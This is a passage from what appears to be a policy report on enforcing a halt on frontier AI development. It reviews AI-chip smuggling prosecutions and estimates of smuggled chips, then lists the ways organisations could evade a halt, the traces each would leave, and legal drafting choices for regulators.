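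Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. His sentencing is due in September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and his trial has reportedly moved to March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it says an independent review found that its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence of a scheme, but it doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang did.

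Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, the month the United States tightened the controls. The indictment came 29 months later. In that time, an AI developer that got hardware this way could have finished several training runs.

### Operation Gatekeeper

A smaller case rests on firmer evidence because the main defendant, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export, as did his Texas company, Hao Global. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, which announced the pleas that December under the name Operation Gatekeeper, states that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Epoch AI, relying on the plea agreement, counts 1,776 chips as having reached China. The department announced the pleas and the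 seizure of chips on the same day that Trump decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

Hao Global served as the American buyer. A sale from one American company to another needs no export licence, so the supplier had less reason to ask where the chips would end up. Court documents described by The Wire China show that a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and that two days later Hsu paid the same sum to the computer manufacturer Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for boards carrying 2,400 chips. A bank could see where the money for such a deposit came from, while a supplier would see only a payment from an American customer. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention Lenovo or accuse any supplier of wrongdoing.

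Export paperwork was the other check that failed. Hsu and his associates falsified the descriptions of the goods and the names of the recipients, and customs officers cannot open every crate of computer parts. In announcing the case, the U.S. Department of Justice did not disclose what started the investigation, but it reported that Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers originating in China and that the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Neither this announcement nor the Super Micro one mentions an informant, though prosecutors often protect such sources. Whistleblower rewards might bring more informants forward.

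Two other men face charges, which they had not admitted when the department announced the case. Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, allegedly worked with people who used straw purchasers, buyers who pose as the final customer while acting for someone else. His workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, allegedly helped arrange inspections of the relabelled goods. After federal officers detained a shipment, he allegedly discussed what false story might get it released. Besides keeping the chips in the country, the detention seems to have helped by giving the people behind the shipment a reason to contact the authorities and explain themselves.

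American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six similar investigations under the Trump administration by November 2026, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. One indictment alleges a plan to send chips through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Singapore is prosecuting five people and six companies over servers bought through a local supplier, Aperia International. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the newest charges concern two companies that bought 917 servers in 41 transactions over nine months. Prosecutors say the buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to a crime by Aperia. The case shows that a country can act against intermediaries under its own criminal law as well as enforcing American controls.

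### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, imported about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, nearly twice the value cited in the Super Micro indictment. Prosecutors have disclosed no charges against it, and the evidence that its chips went to China is circumstantial.

The main evidence is Bloomberg's reporting, quoted by Epoch AI, that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025 but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit, at a site Nvidia had not catalogued, or with a lawful buyer. Epoch AI estimates that anywhere from none to all of them were diverted, which seems fair.

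Megaspeed's ownership is the other concern. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit organisation that investigates illicit networks through public records, found a web of beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. Such ties are not an offence. But Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, argued in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* that the company's ownership claims and possible links to sanctioned organisations should have made Nvidia question the sales. If he is right, Nvidia did not adequately check who was behind a very large customer. The Justice Department is also reportedly investigating a personal relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, who founded Megaspeed. Whatever that inquiry finds, regulators have reason not to rely entirely on suppliers to vet major buyers, since suppliers profit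 from the sales.

Official monitoring seems to have raised the alarm, rather than the supplier. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, while BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected a site and interviewed the company's then chief executive, Alice Huang (Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* summarises the official chronology). Business Standard's *Explained* notes that the department did not blacklist Megaspeed at that point. Seventeen months later, in November 2026, it added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive goods covered by American export rules. BIS will presume that it should refuse such licences.

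Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) stresses that the department listed the companies because of a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any diversion had taken place. An agency that can act on risk does not have to wait for proof, though in this case it still waited a long time. BIS had to name all seven companies individually, whereas a 50 per cent ownership rule would cover any company at least half owned by listed firms.

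Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law. On 12 November it said it had cooperated with American inspections and hired a US law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could settle most of the dispute over the 50,000 chips if someone independent matches each chip's serial number to the import records. Malaysia, where Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix imported hardware, is investigating whether any of it left the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said there is no evidence that it did, Tom's Hardware reports.

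Analysts also disagree about what the blacklisting achieves. Chris McGuire, a former American export-control official, argues that it will barely affect Megaspeed's supply, because BIS left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that the presumption of refusal does matter, because a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. According to its headline, weaker chips may still get through.

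### Subsidiaries and rented computers abroad

A Chinese company can use chips without bringing them into China by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in another country. American rules generally permit this, subject to restrictions on the end use and checks against sanctions lists. Epoch AI therefore leaves such use out of its smuggling figures. According to Outlook India, the New York Times has reported that a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027, with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers, is expected to supply a large Chinese technology company.

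A Chinese company can also set up a subsidiary in a country that faces looser controls and buy the hardware there. The October 2023 rules were meant to close this gap by requiring a licence whenever the buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was. This works only if the seller finds out who the parent is. Apex Enterprise Solutions of Singapore, one of the companies blacklisted alongside Megaspeed, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, but the official listing does not name a parent, according to Bot Mutiny. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal avenue to protect its rights.

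The US government issued guidance on overseas subsidiaries in May 2026, and a broader rule has applied since 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to ship high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary. In those countries, the government no longer has to discover a buyer's hidden Chinese parent before requiring a licence. However, honest local companies face paperwork and delay, and the rule doesn't affect buyers elsewhere. Buyers also have a new reason to pose as American-owned, so regulators will need to check claims of American ownership too.

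A national AI halt could have a similar gap if it applied only to data centres inside the country. A developer could then rent computers abroad and direct the training from its existing office. No chip would cross a border, so there would be none of the customs records and shipping documents seen in the smuggling cases. Investigators would have to rely on payments, network traffic and the cloud provider's customer records.

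### How many chips

Prosecutions show how some smugglers worked, but not how much smuggling there was. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in violation of the controls by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI reached these figures by two routes. The first counts chips leaving the lawful supply chain. Epoch collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025 amounting to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, reduced the figure for claims that may be false or exaggerated, and then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, so each known chip stands for roughly four. Nobody has measured that fraction for AI chips, and the assumption draws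 on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). The plausible range runs from 10 per cent, which would make the true total ten times the known amount, to 80 per cent, which would make it only a quarter larger. This route gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second route starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise openly enough for journalists to find them. It multiplies the probable number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000, and adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. The median estimate is about 700,000. Epoch AI then combines the estimates from the two routes, giving more weight to the first.

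| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist produced the first of these estimates for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and based it on dealers in China. It is now mainly of historical interest, because smuggling seems to have grown in 2025 and shifted to faster chips. The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its second route on the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

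The total also depends heavily on two cases. In Epoch AI's table of allegations, Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for about 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the total. The Super Micro case has produced one guilty plea, and the Megaspeed case has produced no charges. If the Megaspeed census finds every chip, the supply-side estimate should fall noticeably. The remaining cases are much smaller, down to a student carrying six chips. This is mildly encouraging for a regulator, because watching a few very large buyers closely might cover most of the computing power. However, large diversions may also be easier to detect, in which case the undetected ones would tend to be small.

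C4ADS found much smaller numbers in public records. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million as part of larger contracts. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents name. The findings are still evidence that restricted chips reach identifiable users, which an estimate based on dealers cannot show.

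Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, and that the company's newest systems were too large and heavy to smuggle easily. Hsu has since admitted exporting restricted chips in the months up to and including that May, so this broad denial has not held up. Nvidia's narrower claim, that it complies with the rules and cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels, is easier to defend (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The company may well be unable to track a chip that changes hands several times, though it did catalogue 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites.

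Journalists could count chip dealers in China because the dealers broke no Chinese law and wanted customers to find them. Dealers would probably stop selling so openly under a halt, since they would have much more reason to hide if the buyers' country also banned the sale or use of the chips. Epoch AI's second route would then lose most of its data. The supply-side route would still work, particularly if manufacturers had to record each chip's first buyer.

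### Comparing trade records

Every export from one country should appear as an import in another, so investigators can look for shipments that only one side recorded. For example, if China recorded importing far more servers from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded exporting to China, the difference would be worth investigating.

Smuggling could produce such a gap if an exporter gave Malaysian officials a false description or destination but the Chinese importer, who had no reason to hide the purchase at home, declared the goods accurately. But such a gap can also have innocent causes. Chinese customs record where goods were made, whereas an exporting country usually records where it believes they are going. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore or Hong Kong can therefore appear as a Malaysian export to Singapore or Hong Kong and as a Chinese import from Malaysia. The two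 countries may also classify the same machine differently or count it in different months. Freight and insurance, which are usually included in import values but not in export values, add a small difference.

Servers are also too broad a category to identify AI hardware. Most kinds of server contain no restricted chip, and China may buy them freely. Investigators would need records of individual shipments, showing the model, weight, declared value and each company that handled them, to work out how much of a gap consisted of AI servers. C4ADS had some records of this kind and identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in all, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. That is less than 3 per cent of the $510 million of servers that Company-1 allegedly sent to China in a few weeks of 2025, so such records are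 better for choosing which routes to examine than for estimating how many chips took them.

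## Evasion patterns to expect and the traces they leave

Most of the chip-smuggling cases became public after the hardware had gone. A regulator who expects a halt can start earlier by drawing up a threat assessment during the notice period. The assessment lists the organisations that could continue the covered activity, why each might do so, and the traces it would probably leave.

Officials should collect a baseline first. Many of the traces described below are changes, such as a data centre's new owner or a research team's new employer, which officials can recognise only by comparing them with an earlier record. A useful baseline would show who owned the large clusters, where the leading researchers worked, and which cloud contracts each developer held on a particular date. Officials could get much of this from company filings, chip suppliers and voluntary answers before they have any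 new powers. If they compile the baseline late in the notice period, it may already include the preparations they hoped to find.

### Who would evade a halt

Few organisations could achieve much by evading a halt on frontier models (the most capable of their time), and most of those would probably comply. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level if a treaty made such research a crime. Scher calls the figure speculative, and it depends on people believing that governments will enforce the treaty.

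The possible evaders Scher considers are established developers, secret state projects, and academics or other researchers with few resources. Each group lacks something different.

An established developer has chips, skilled staff and experience, but it would struggle to hide because officials know its name, sites and suppliers. Scher describes these companies as generally law-abiding, and they would still have a business to protect if the halt let them keep selling existing models. Their main reason to evade would be competition. A developer might suspect that a rival was secretly continuing, or want to be ahead when the halt ended. If only the United States halted, a developer might also worry about foreign companies. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that China would then take about a year to catch up, while MIRI's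 researchers expect it to take six months.

A state-backed programme can operate without profit, pay for hardware from public funds and keep chips at military sites that inspectors cannot easily enter. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips to keep an unmonitored capability after it begins. Researchers would be harder to secure. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of researchers relevant to frontier development worldwide, and Barnett thinks a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. This obstacle would shrink if AI systems did most of the research, as the leading developers intend. A national regulator might encounter such a programme only indirectly, for example as a foreign fund that buys a data centre or a defence contractor that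 claims an exemption.

A small group with ideological motives, such as the belief that everyone should have access to powerful AI, may not care about revenue or fines, but it is limited by its resources. Scher expects such groups to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a new approach that needs much less computation. Some might publish their results or organise events to influence others, and an investigator could then find them by reading what they post.

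People can also move between these groups. A researcher who leaves a developer just before a halt may be retiring, joining a foreign programme or starting a group with like-minded colleagues, so the baseline should cover individuals as well as organisations.

### Whether a hidden model can make money

A commercial developer may seem to have no reason to evade the rules, because selling access to a hidden model would reveal it, and training one would cost too much to leave it unsold. Three academics at the University of California, Berkeley, who support a pause, argue in Mint that training a model well beyond today's best would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The owner would have to convince everyone that the chips were doing something else, such as running finished models to answer customers' requests (inference). The company would also lose the income the chips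 could have earned from serving customers.

However, a developer can benefit from a model without selling it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected developers to use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else could use them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that companies typically use their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before release, and may never release some of them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company said that one of them was a research prototype for internal use that it had never intended to release (Fortune, 2026).

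Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers what companies would do with a model that could speed up AI research itself. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it internal and a fifth expected them to release it. The others thought it would depend on the company or on government. Interviewees mentioned competitive advantage as a reason for secrecy in 12 interviews, and the shortage of computing power in 10. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. But interviewees also mentioned financial pressure to release in 10 interviews. A startup founder said that the big laboratories have to raise perhaps another $20 billion every year, and that investors want revenue to grow.

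These interviews are only moderately good evidence about a halt. The researchers invited 182 people, so those who agreed may be unusual, and the questions were about secrecy that is currently lawful. A company that keeps a lawful model secret needs its staff to be discreet, but under a halt it would need them to join in an offence, which any of them could report.

A company could also profit indirectly by using a hidden model to improve a product it may lawfully sell. One interviewee already expected developers to hold back their largest models and sell cheaper ones derived from them. Under a halt, the trace would be a permitted product that improved more than its declared training could explain, and Scher lists testing for unexplained gains among the possible checks. Such gains would give regulators a reason to ask for the training records, but they wouldn't prove a violation. According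 to *Beyond Training* (2026), a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can reach frontier-level performance if it uses enough computation on each task.

Foreign sales are harder to assess, because there is no known case of a developer secretly selling a forbidden model abroad. Such a sale seems feasible. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of only a few, so a foreign buyer would not need a large data centre. A government or company not subject to the rule might also have reasons to keep the sale secret. But the seller would have to receive and explain a large payment, and the buyer could expose the seller at any time.

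The profit argument is therefore fairly convincing for a company that depends on public sales and new investors, but much weaker for a rich company that could use the model internally. A regulator can infer almost nothing from it about states or ideological groups.

Legislators can also reduce the incentive to evade. In an invented example, a hidden model would cost $50 million to train, would be worth $500 million to its developer, and would lose all its value if investigators found it. If the chance of discovery were one in four, the fine would have to exceed $1.3 billion to make evasion unprofitable on average. If the chance were one in two, a fine above $400 million would be enough. Better detection can therefore greatly reduce the fine needed for deterrence. Prison sentences work differently, because managers have to serve them personally.

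The law also has to cover internal use clearly. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) note that models used only inside a company produce none of the user reports, press coverage or outside testing that would alert a regulator. They found that, as of January 2026, the laws in California and New York expressly addressed internal use but left important terms such as "extensively" undefined. The EU AI Act seemed to cover models that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for scientific research. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have enforced its requirements only when a developer released a system.

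### New companies and nominee owners

Sanctions and export-control cases show how organisations use companies, owners and foreign sites to evade other rules. Evidence on splitting up training runs comes mainly from modelling, and evidence on disguised training and small-scale research comes mainly from experiments and expert judgement. No regulator has yet tried the checks below in an AI halt, so they are informed proposals.

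A developer could transfer its chips, contracts or staff to a company that the regulator does not yet recognise as a developer. This would be particularly useful under a rule that depends on company size, such as the $1 billion threshold in Jayapal's charter proposal. The transfer should leave a visible mismatch, because a company with no customers or history in computing would suddenly hold an expensive cluster or a large electricity contract. A dormant company, which exists but does no business, might also change its directors and stated purpose shortly before the transfer. Officials should therefore check when a company became active as well as when it was founded.

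Ordinary business produces the same mismatch. Data-centre developers often create a separate company for each site so that lenders have a claim on that site alone, and startups have no history. A developer that can no longer train models also has a good reason to sell its hardware, which regulators should want it to do.

Officials can check whether a sale is real or only on paper by tracing the money and the staff. A real buyer normally pays close to the market price from its own funds or an independent loan, has a use for the chips, and takes control of them. A sale is more suspicious if the seller financed the purchase, kept an option to take the chips back, or left its own engineers in charge. One of these facts alone may be innocent, since sellers often lend to buyers or provide staff during a handover. But a handover should end, so officials can check six months later whether it has.

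A nominee makes a company look independent of the person who controls it. If the rule combines affiliates' holdings, a developer could use nominees to make two related companies look unrelated. If the rule bars someone from the industry, a nominee could hold the shares while that person kept giving orders.

Officials might notice a new owner who lacks both the money and the knowledge to run the business, or a transfer close to an important date. Neither is strong evidence of evasion, because families use trusts to plan inheritances, investors use nominees for privacy, and professional trustees often know little about the companies they hold.

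The better test is who makes decisions and who benefits from them. In the EuroChem case, the judge looked at how the people involved behaved after the transfer as well as at the deed. AI companies will probably leave more evidence of this kind, because someone has to approve each large training run and hold the administrator accounts for the cluster and the model files. If those people still answer to the former owner, the new owner's shares are weak evidence that control has changed. Access records can show this if officials require companies to keep them before the rule takes effect.

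### Relocation and rented computing

A developer could move its staff and hardware to a country where the rule doesn't apply, or stay where it is and rent computing power in such a country. Relocation is easier to detect because it involves new subsidiaries, visas, office leases, hardware exports and electricity contracts. Much of this is also normal for a growing company that wants cheaper power or foreign customers, and researchers whose work has become illegal at home have an honest reason to look for jobs abroad.

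Moving a project abroad completely and openly is lawful if the rule covers only activity inside the country. The difficult cases are partial moves, in which a foreign subsidiary owns the project but people at home still direct it. An investigator can ask who chose the model's design, who approved the budget and where those people were at the time. A foreign office with a few administrators and a very large computing bill would deserve attention.

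Barnett is more concerned about researchers who move to countries that refuse to cooperate, because inspectors could no longer interview them. The home country keeps some influence over a company that still wants customers, investors or staff there, but very little over a group that has left for good.

Renting computing power abroad leaves fewer traces at home, mainly payments and network traffic. Scher suggests that financial intelligence could help detect chip rentals. But companies also rent abroad for many ordinary reasons, such as a shortage at home or to run their service closer to its users.

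The foreign provider can best distinguish these uses. It knows how many chips the customer reserved and for how long, and it may be able to tell training from inference without reading the customer's data. A know-your-customer check should establish who is paying and who will direct the work, including when the customer is a reseller. If the provider's country does not require such checks, the home regulator has to rely on evidence from payments, staff and the company's own records. This is a serious weakness in a national halt, and better investigation at home would only partly offset it.

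### Structuring across companies or sites

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the structuring of computation to financial structuring, in which people split transactions to avoid anti-money-laundering rules. A developer could divide its hardware among companies that each stay below a limit, or divide one training run among several sites or cloud providers.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of training a model across many places. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates the work across computing sites that are far apart. In decentralised training, a community contributes the computing power and no central organisation coordinates the work. The two use much of the same technology, but a distributed project has a coordinator that regulators can license, issue orders to or prosecute. In a decentralised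 project, each contributor may have only a little hardware and may not know how much the others have. No project had become fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025, though some startups were aiming for it.

Both kinds have lawful uses. OpenAI and Google have trained models across several data centres, which makes sense when one site cannot supply enough electricity. Supporters of decentralised training want to reduce the power of the largest companies, and decentralised training could also let people contribute private data without handing it over. Kryś and colleagues think that recent methods make structuring much more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it.

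*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that a developer could exceed a threshold of 10^24 FLOP with about $1.6 million of unregistered hardware, 10^25 FLOP with about $31 million, and 10^26 FLOP with about $3.8 billion. These estimates come from a simulation that extrapolates far beyond published experiments, the largest of which used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so the figure for 10^26 is the least certain.

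If these estimates are roughly right, a small group might be able to afford the hardware to break MIRI's proposed limit. Only a state or one of the largest companies could spend $3.8 billion, and either would have trouble hiding so large a purchase. A legislator who chooses a low threshold should therefore expect more potential evaders, including some with modest budgets.

A wider definition doesn't solve the problem by itself. As MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains, its draft agreement already treated chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, so a split run was forbidden from the start. But if inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. (MIRI has since added a limit on memory to make such networks more expensive.)

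Investigators therefore need evidence that connects the sites. Several small companies might have the same funder, order hardware from the same supplier within a few weeks, or employ the same technicians. But independent businesses can also share a supplier or landlord, and a university may have many small clusters because each department bought its own. Inspection can help separate these cases, since a genuine small site should have its own users and work. MIRI also expects technicians who visit many sites to be a major weakness for the evader, because any of them could report the network. That seems right for a large operation, but a smaller run would need fewer sites and people, so fewer technicians could report it. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly note that smaller individual facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

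### Relabelling training as permitted use

If a regulator already knows about a developer's data centres, the developer may find it easier to misreport what they are used for than to hide them. Most proposals would still allow inference, and some would encourage safety research, so a company could report forbidden training as either.

One option from AI Futures Project would require companies to use a minimum share of their computing for outside customers (for example, 70 per cent) and another share for safety research (for example, 25 per cent). Auditors with extensive access to each company would check that the customer work is real. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because they could otherwise use their permitted business to help train their next model.

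Safety research is harder to check. AI Futures Project expects most projects to mix safety work with work that makes models more capable, and doubts that a regulator could reliably separate the two. It proposes making companies publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety research allowance to improve its models would then pay for the work and share the benefit with its competitors. This avoids having to judge each project, but it does less to deter a company that cares more about having the model than about whether competitors benefit too. It could also make the safety research less useful, because companies would keep their best methods out of it.

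When a company claims its chips were running inference, the simplest trace of evasion is a gap between the computing it reports and the business it can show. If it says 50,000 chips served customers for a month, there should be requests, users and usually bills to match. A gap may still be innocent, because companies give free access, test new versions and keep spare capacity for busy periods. An auditor can compare several months, since spare capacity should rise and fall with demand, and ask customers to confirm the largest accounts.

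Readings from the chips could provide a second check. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a method that identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy from measurements such as power, temperature and memory use, without looking at the model or the data. Accuracy was lower for some deliberately disguised workloads. The method was tested on at most eight chips at a time and needs readings that the operator cannot falsify, so it is not ready to monitor a large data centre run by a determined evader.

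Even a highly accurate method produces false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of lawful work, one check of 1,000 lawful machines would produce about 18. Officials could use a flag to decide where to send an auditor, but it would be poor evidence for a penalty. A large hidden run must continue for months, which gives auditors many chances to notice that the readings, the bills and the company's explanation do not agree.

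### Research that needs little computation

An organisation could also stop large training runs but keep working on better algorithms. This would let it resume quickly when the halt ended, or eventually train a capable model with much less hardware. Scher cites a study which found that developers had produced around half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. That is half the amount that anyone could keep outside monitored facilities under MIRI's draft, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size.

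Barnett reports estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about 10^24 in a little over two years. At the higher rate, the same reduction would take less than seven months. Progress would presumably be much slower during a halt, with fewer people and less money, but these figures explain why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips.

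Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more hardware to find out which are worth using. These larger tests are easier to detect than the small experiments. A secret group could therefore collect many promising ideas without knowing which would work at full scale.

The early traces mostly concern people. A team might stay together after its project ended, move to a new employer with no obvious product, or suddenly stop publishing. The German submarine designers in The Hague would have fitted this description fairly well. But innocent teams can fit it too, such as a group of friends who founded a medical software company, and researchers often stop publishing when they join a business that values secrecy. To help tell the difference, officials can compare the team's declared project with its spending, its records and what its members say in interviews.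 Researchers usually write down their ideas and experiments, as Scher notes, so a genuine project should have a history that makes sense.

None of this works well until legislators decide which research is forbidden. Scher deliberately leaves that question open. If the definition is vague, officials may investigate people because of their skills and former employers, and honest researchers will have little idea how to avoid suspicion.

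### Matching patterns to evaders

The threat assessment should list, for each organisation, the evasion patterns that suit its resources. Relabelling and transfers to related companies suit an established developer, because it already has hardware and a lawful business that can hide the work. A state-backed programme has more use for stockpiled chips, military sites and researchers recruited from abroad. A small ideological group would probably rely on research that needs few chips, or on decentralised training. A regulator should revise these judgements of likelihood when new information arrives.

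Each trace in the table has a common innocent explanation, so one alone would rarely justify more than a question. Several traces together are stronger evidence if they come from independent sources. For example, a change of owner, a loan from the former owner and a cluster that the former owner's engineers still operate would together usually justify a formal investigation.

| Pattern | Purpose | Trace | Innocent explanation | Check |
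|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or dormant company takes over assets | Move chips, contracts or staff to a company the regulator does not recognise as a developer | Costly hardware in a company with no relevant history | Separate company for each site, a startup, or a genuine sale | Price, source of funds, real customers, and who operates the chips after the handover |
| Nominee owner | Hide control or keep related companies apart | New owner without money or expertise; transfer close to a key date | Inheritance planning, privacy, or a professional trustee | Who approves training runs, holds administrator access and receives the benefits |
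| Relocation or remote rental | Continue under another country's law | Foreign subsidiaries, staff moves, or large payments to cloud providers | Cheaper power, foreign customers, or a shortage of computing at home | Who directs the work and from where; the provider's customer and usage records |
| Structuring | Keep each company or site below a threshold | Small sites with common funders, suppliers or technicians | Independent users, university departments, or limited electricity at one site | Add up related holdings; inspect sites for their own users and work |
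| Relabelling | Continue training on declared hardware | Reported inference or safety work that does not match customers, bills or results | Free access, testing, or spare capacity | Auditors, customer confirmation, chip readings and published research |
| Research with little computation | Improve algorithms for later use | Specialist team with no clear product, or a sudden stop in publishing | Permitted research, or a new employer that values secrecy | Compare the declared project with spending, records and interviews |

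## Writing the rule so that early preparation does not defeat it

Officials can act on these traces only if the conduct behind them breaks a rule. Moving chips to a new company or hurrying to finish a training run is lawful until a statute covers it. A regulator's powers therefore depend heavily on choices legislators make before the halt or licensing regime begins.

### When the rule takes effect

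A longer notice period lets an organisation finish more before the rule applies. If chips sustain 40 per cent of their top speed, as assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in six months, six times California's threshold. A developer could lawfully do all of this computation before a halt with six months' notice took effect.

A standstill clause removes this opportunity by freezing the covered activity on the day of the announcement, while officials work out the permanent rules. AI Futures Project recommends roughly this order, starting with a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The ban might work by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. More precise limits would follow. The group thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation,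 but that companies might get around a simple pause by generating training data early and storing it until they can train again.

An immediate standstill is also blunt, as the order of June 2026 was. A ban on training would disrupt customers less than that order did, because existing models could stay on sale. But a developer would still have to work out within hours which of its experiments the ban covered.

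Legislators must also decide at what level to freeze capabilities. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes freezing each company at its current level from letting weaker companies catch up with the leader. Letting them catch up sounds fairer, but several companies could then continue large training runs, and inspectors would have to judge how capable each model was becoming. Freezing every company at its current level is easier to enforce, though it protects the leader's advantage.

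A few weeks' notice would give honest companies time to take legal advice and apply for licences, but it would also leave time to change a company's owners on paper. A look-back clause addresses this by covering transfers made before the rule takes effect. Under American bankruptcy law, for example, a trustee can undo transfers made in the two years before a bankruptcy filing if the debtor meant to defraud creditors. Similarly, if a developer moved chips to a related company after an AI halt was announced, officials could still count them as the developer's own when applying a threshold.

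The clause needs a calendar date, such as the day a sponsor introduced the bill. "The first credible sign of a rule" is a reasonable way to think about the notice period, but it would be a poor legal test because every company would argue about when the sign appeared.

### How far back the law can reach

The US Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which punish conduct that was lawful at the time. Congress therefore could not make it a crime to have bought chips before the law passed, but it probably could make it a crime to keep them undeclared afterwards. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against possessing alcohol, even if the owner had bought it lawfully before the ban, because the penalty was for continuing to possess it. Chips bought during a notice period are a close parallel.

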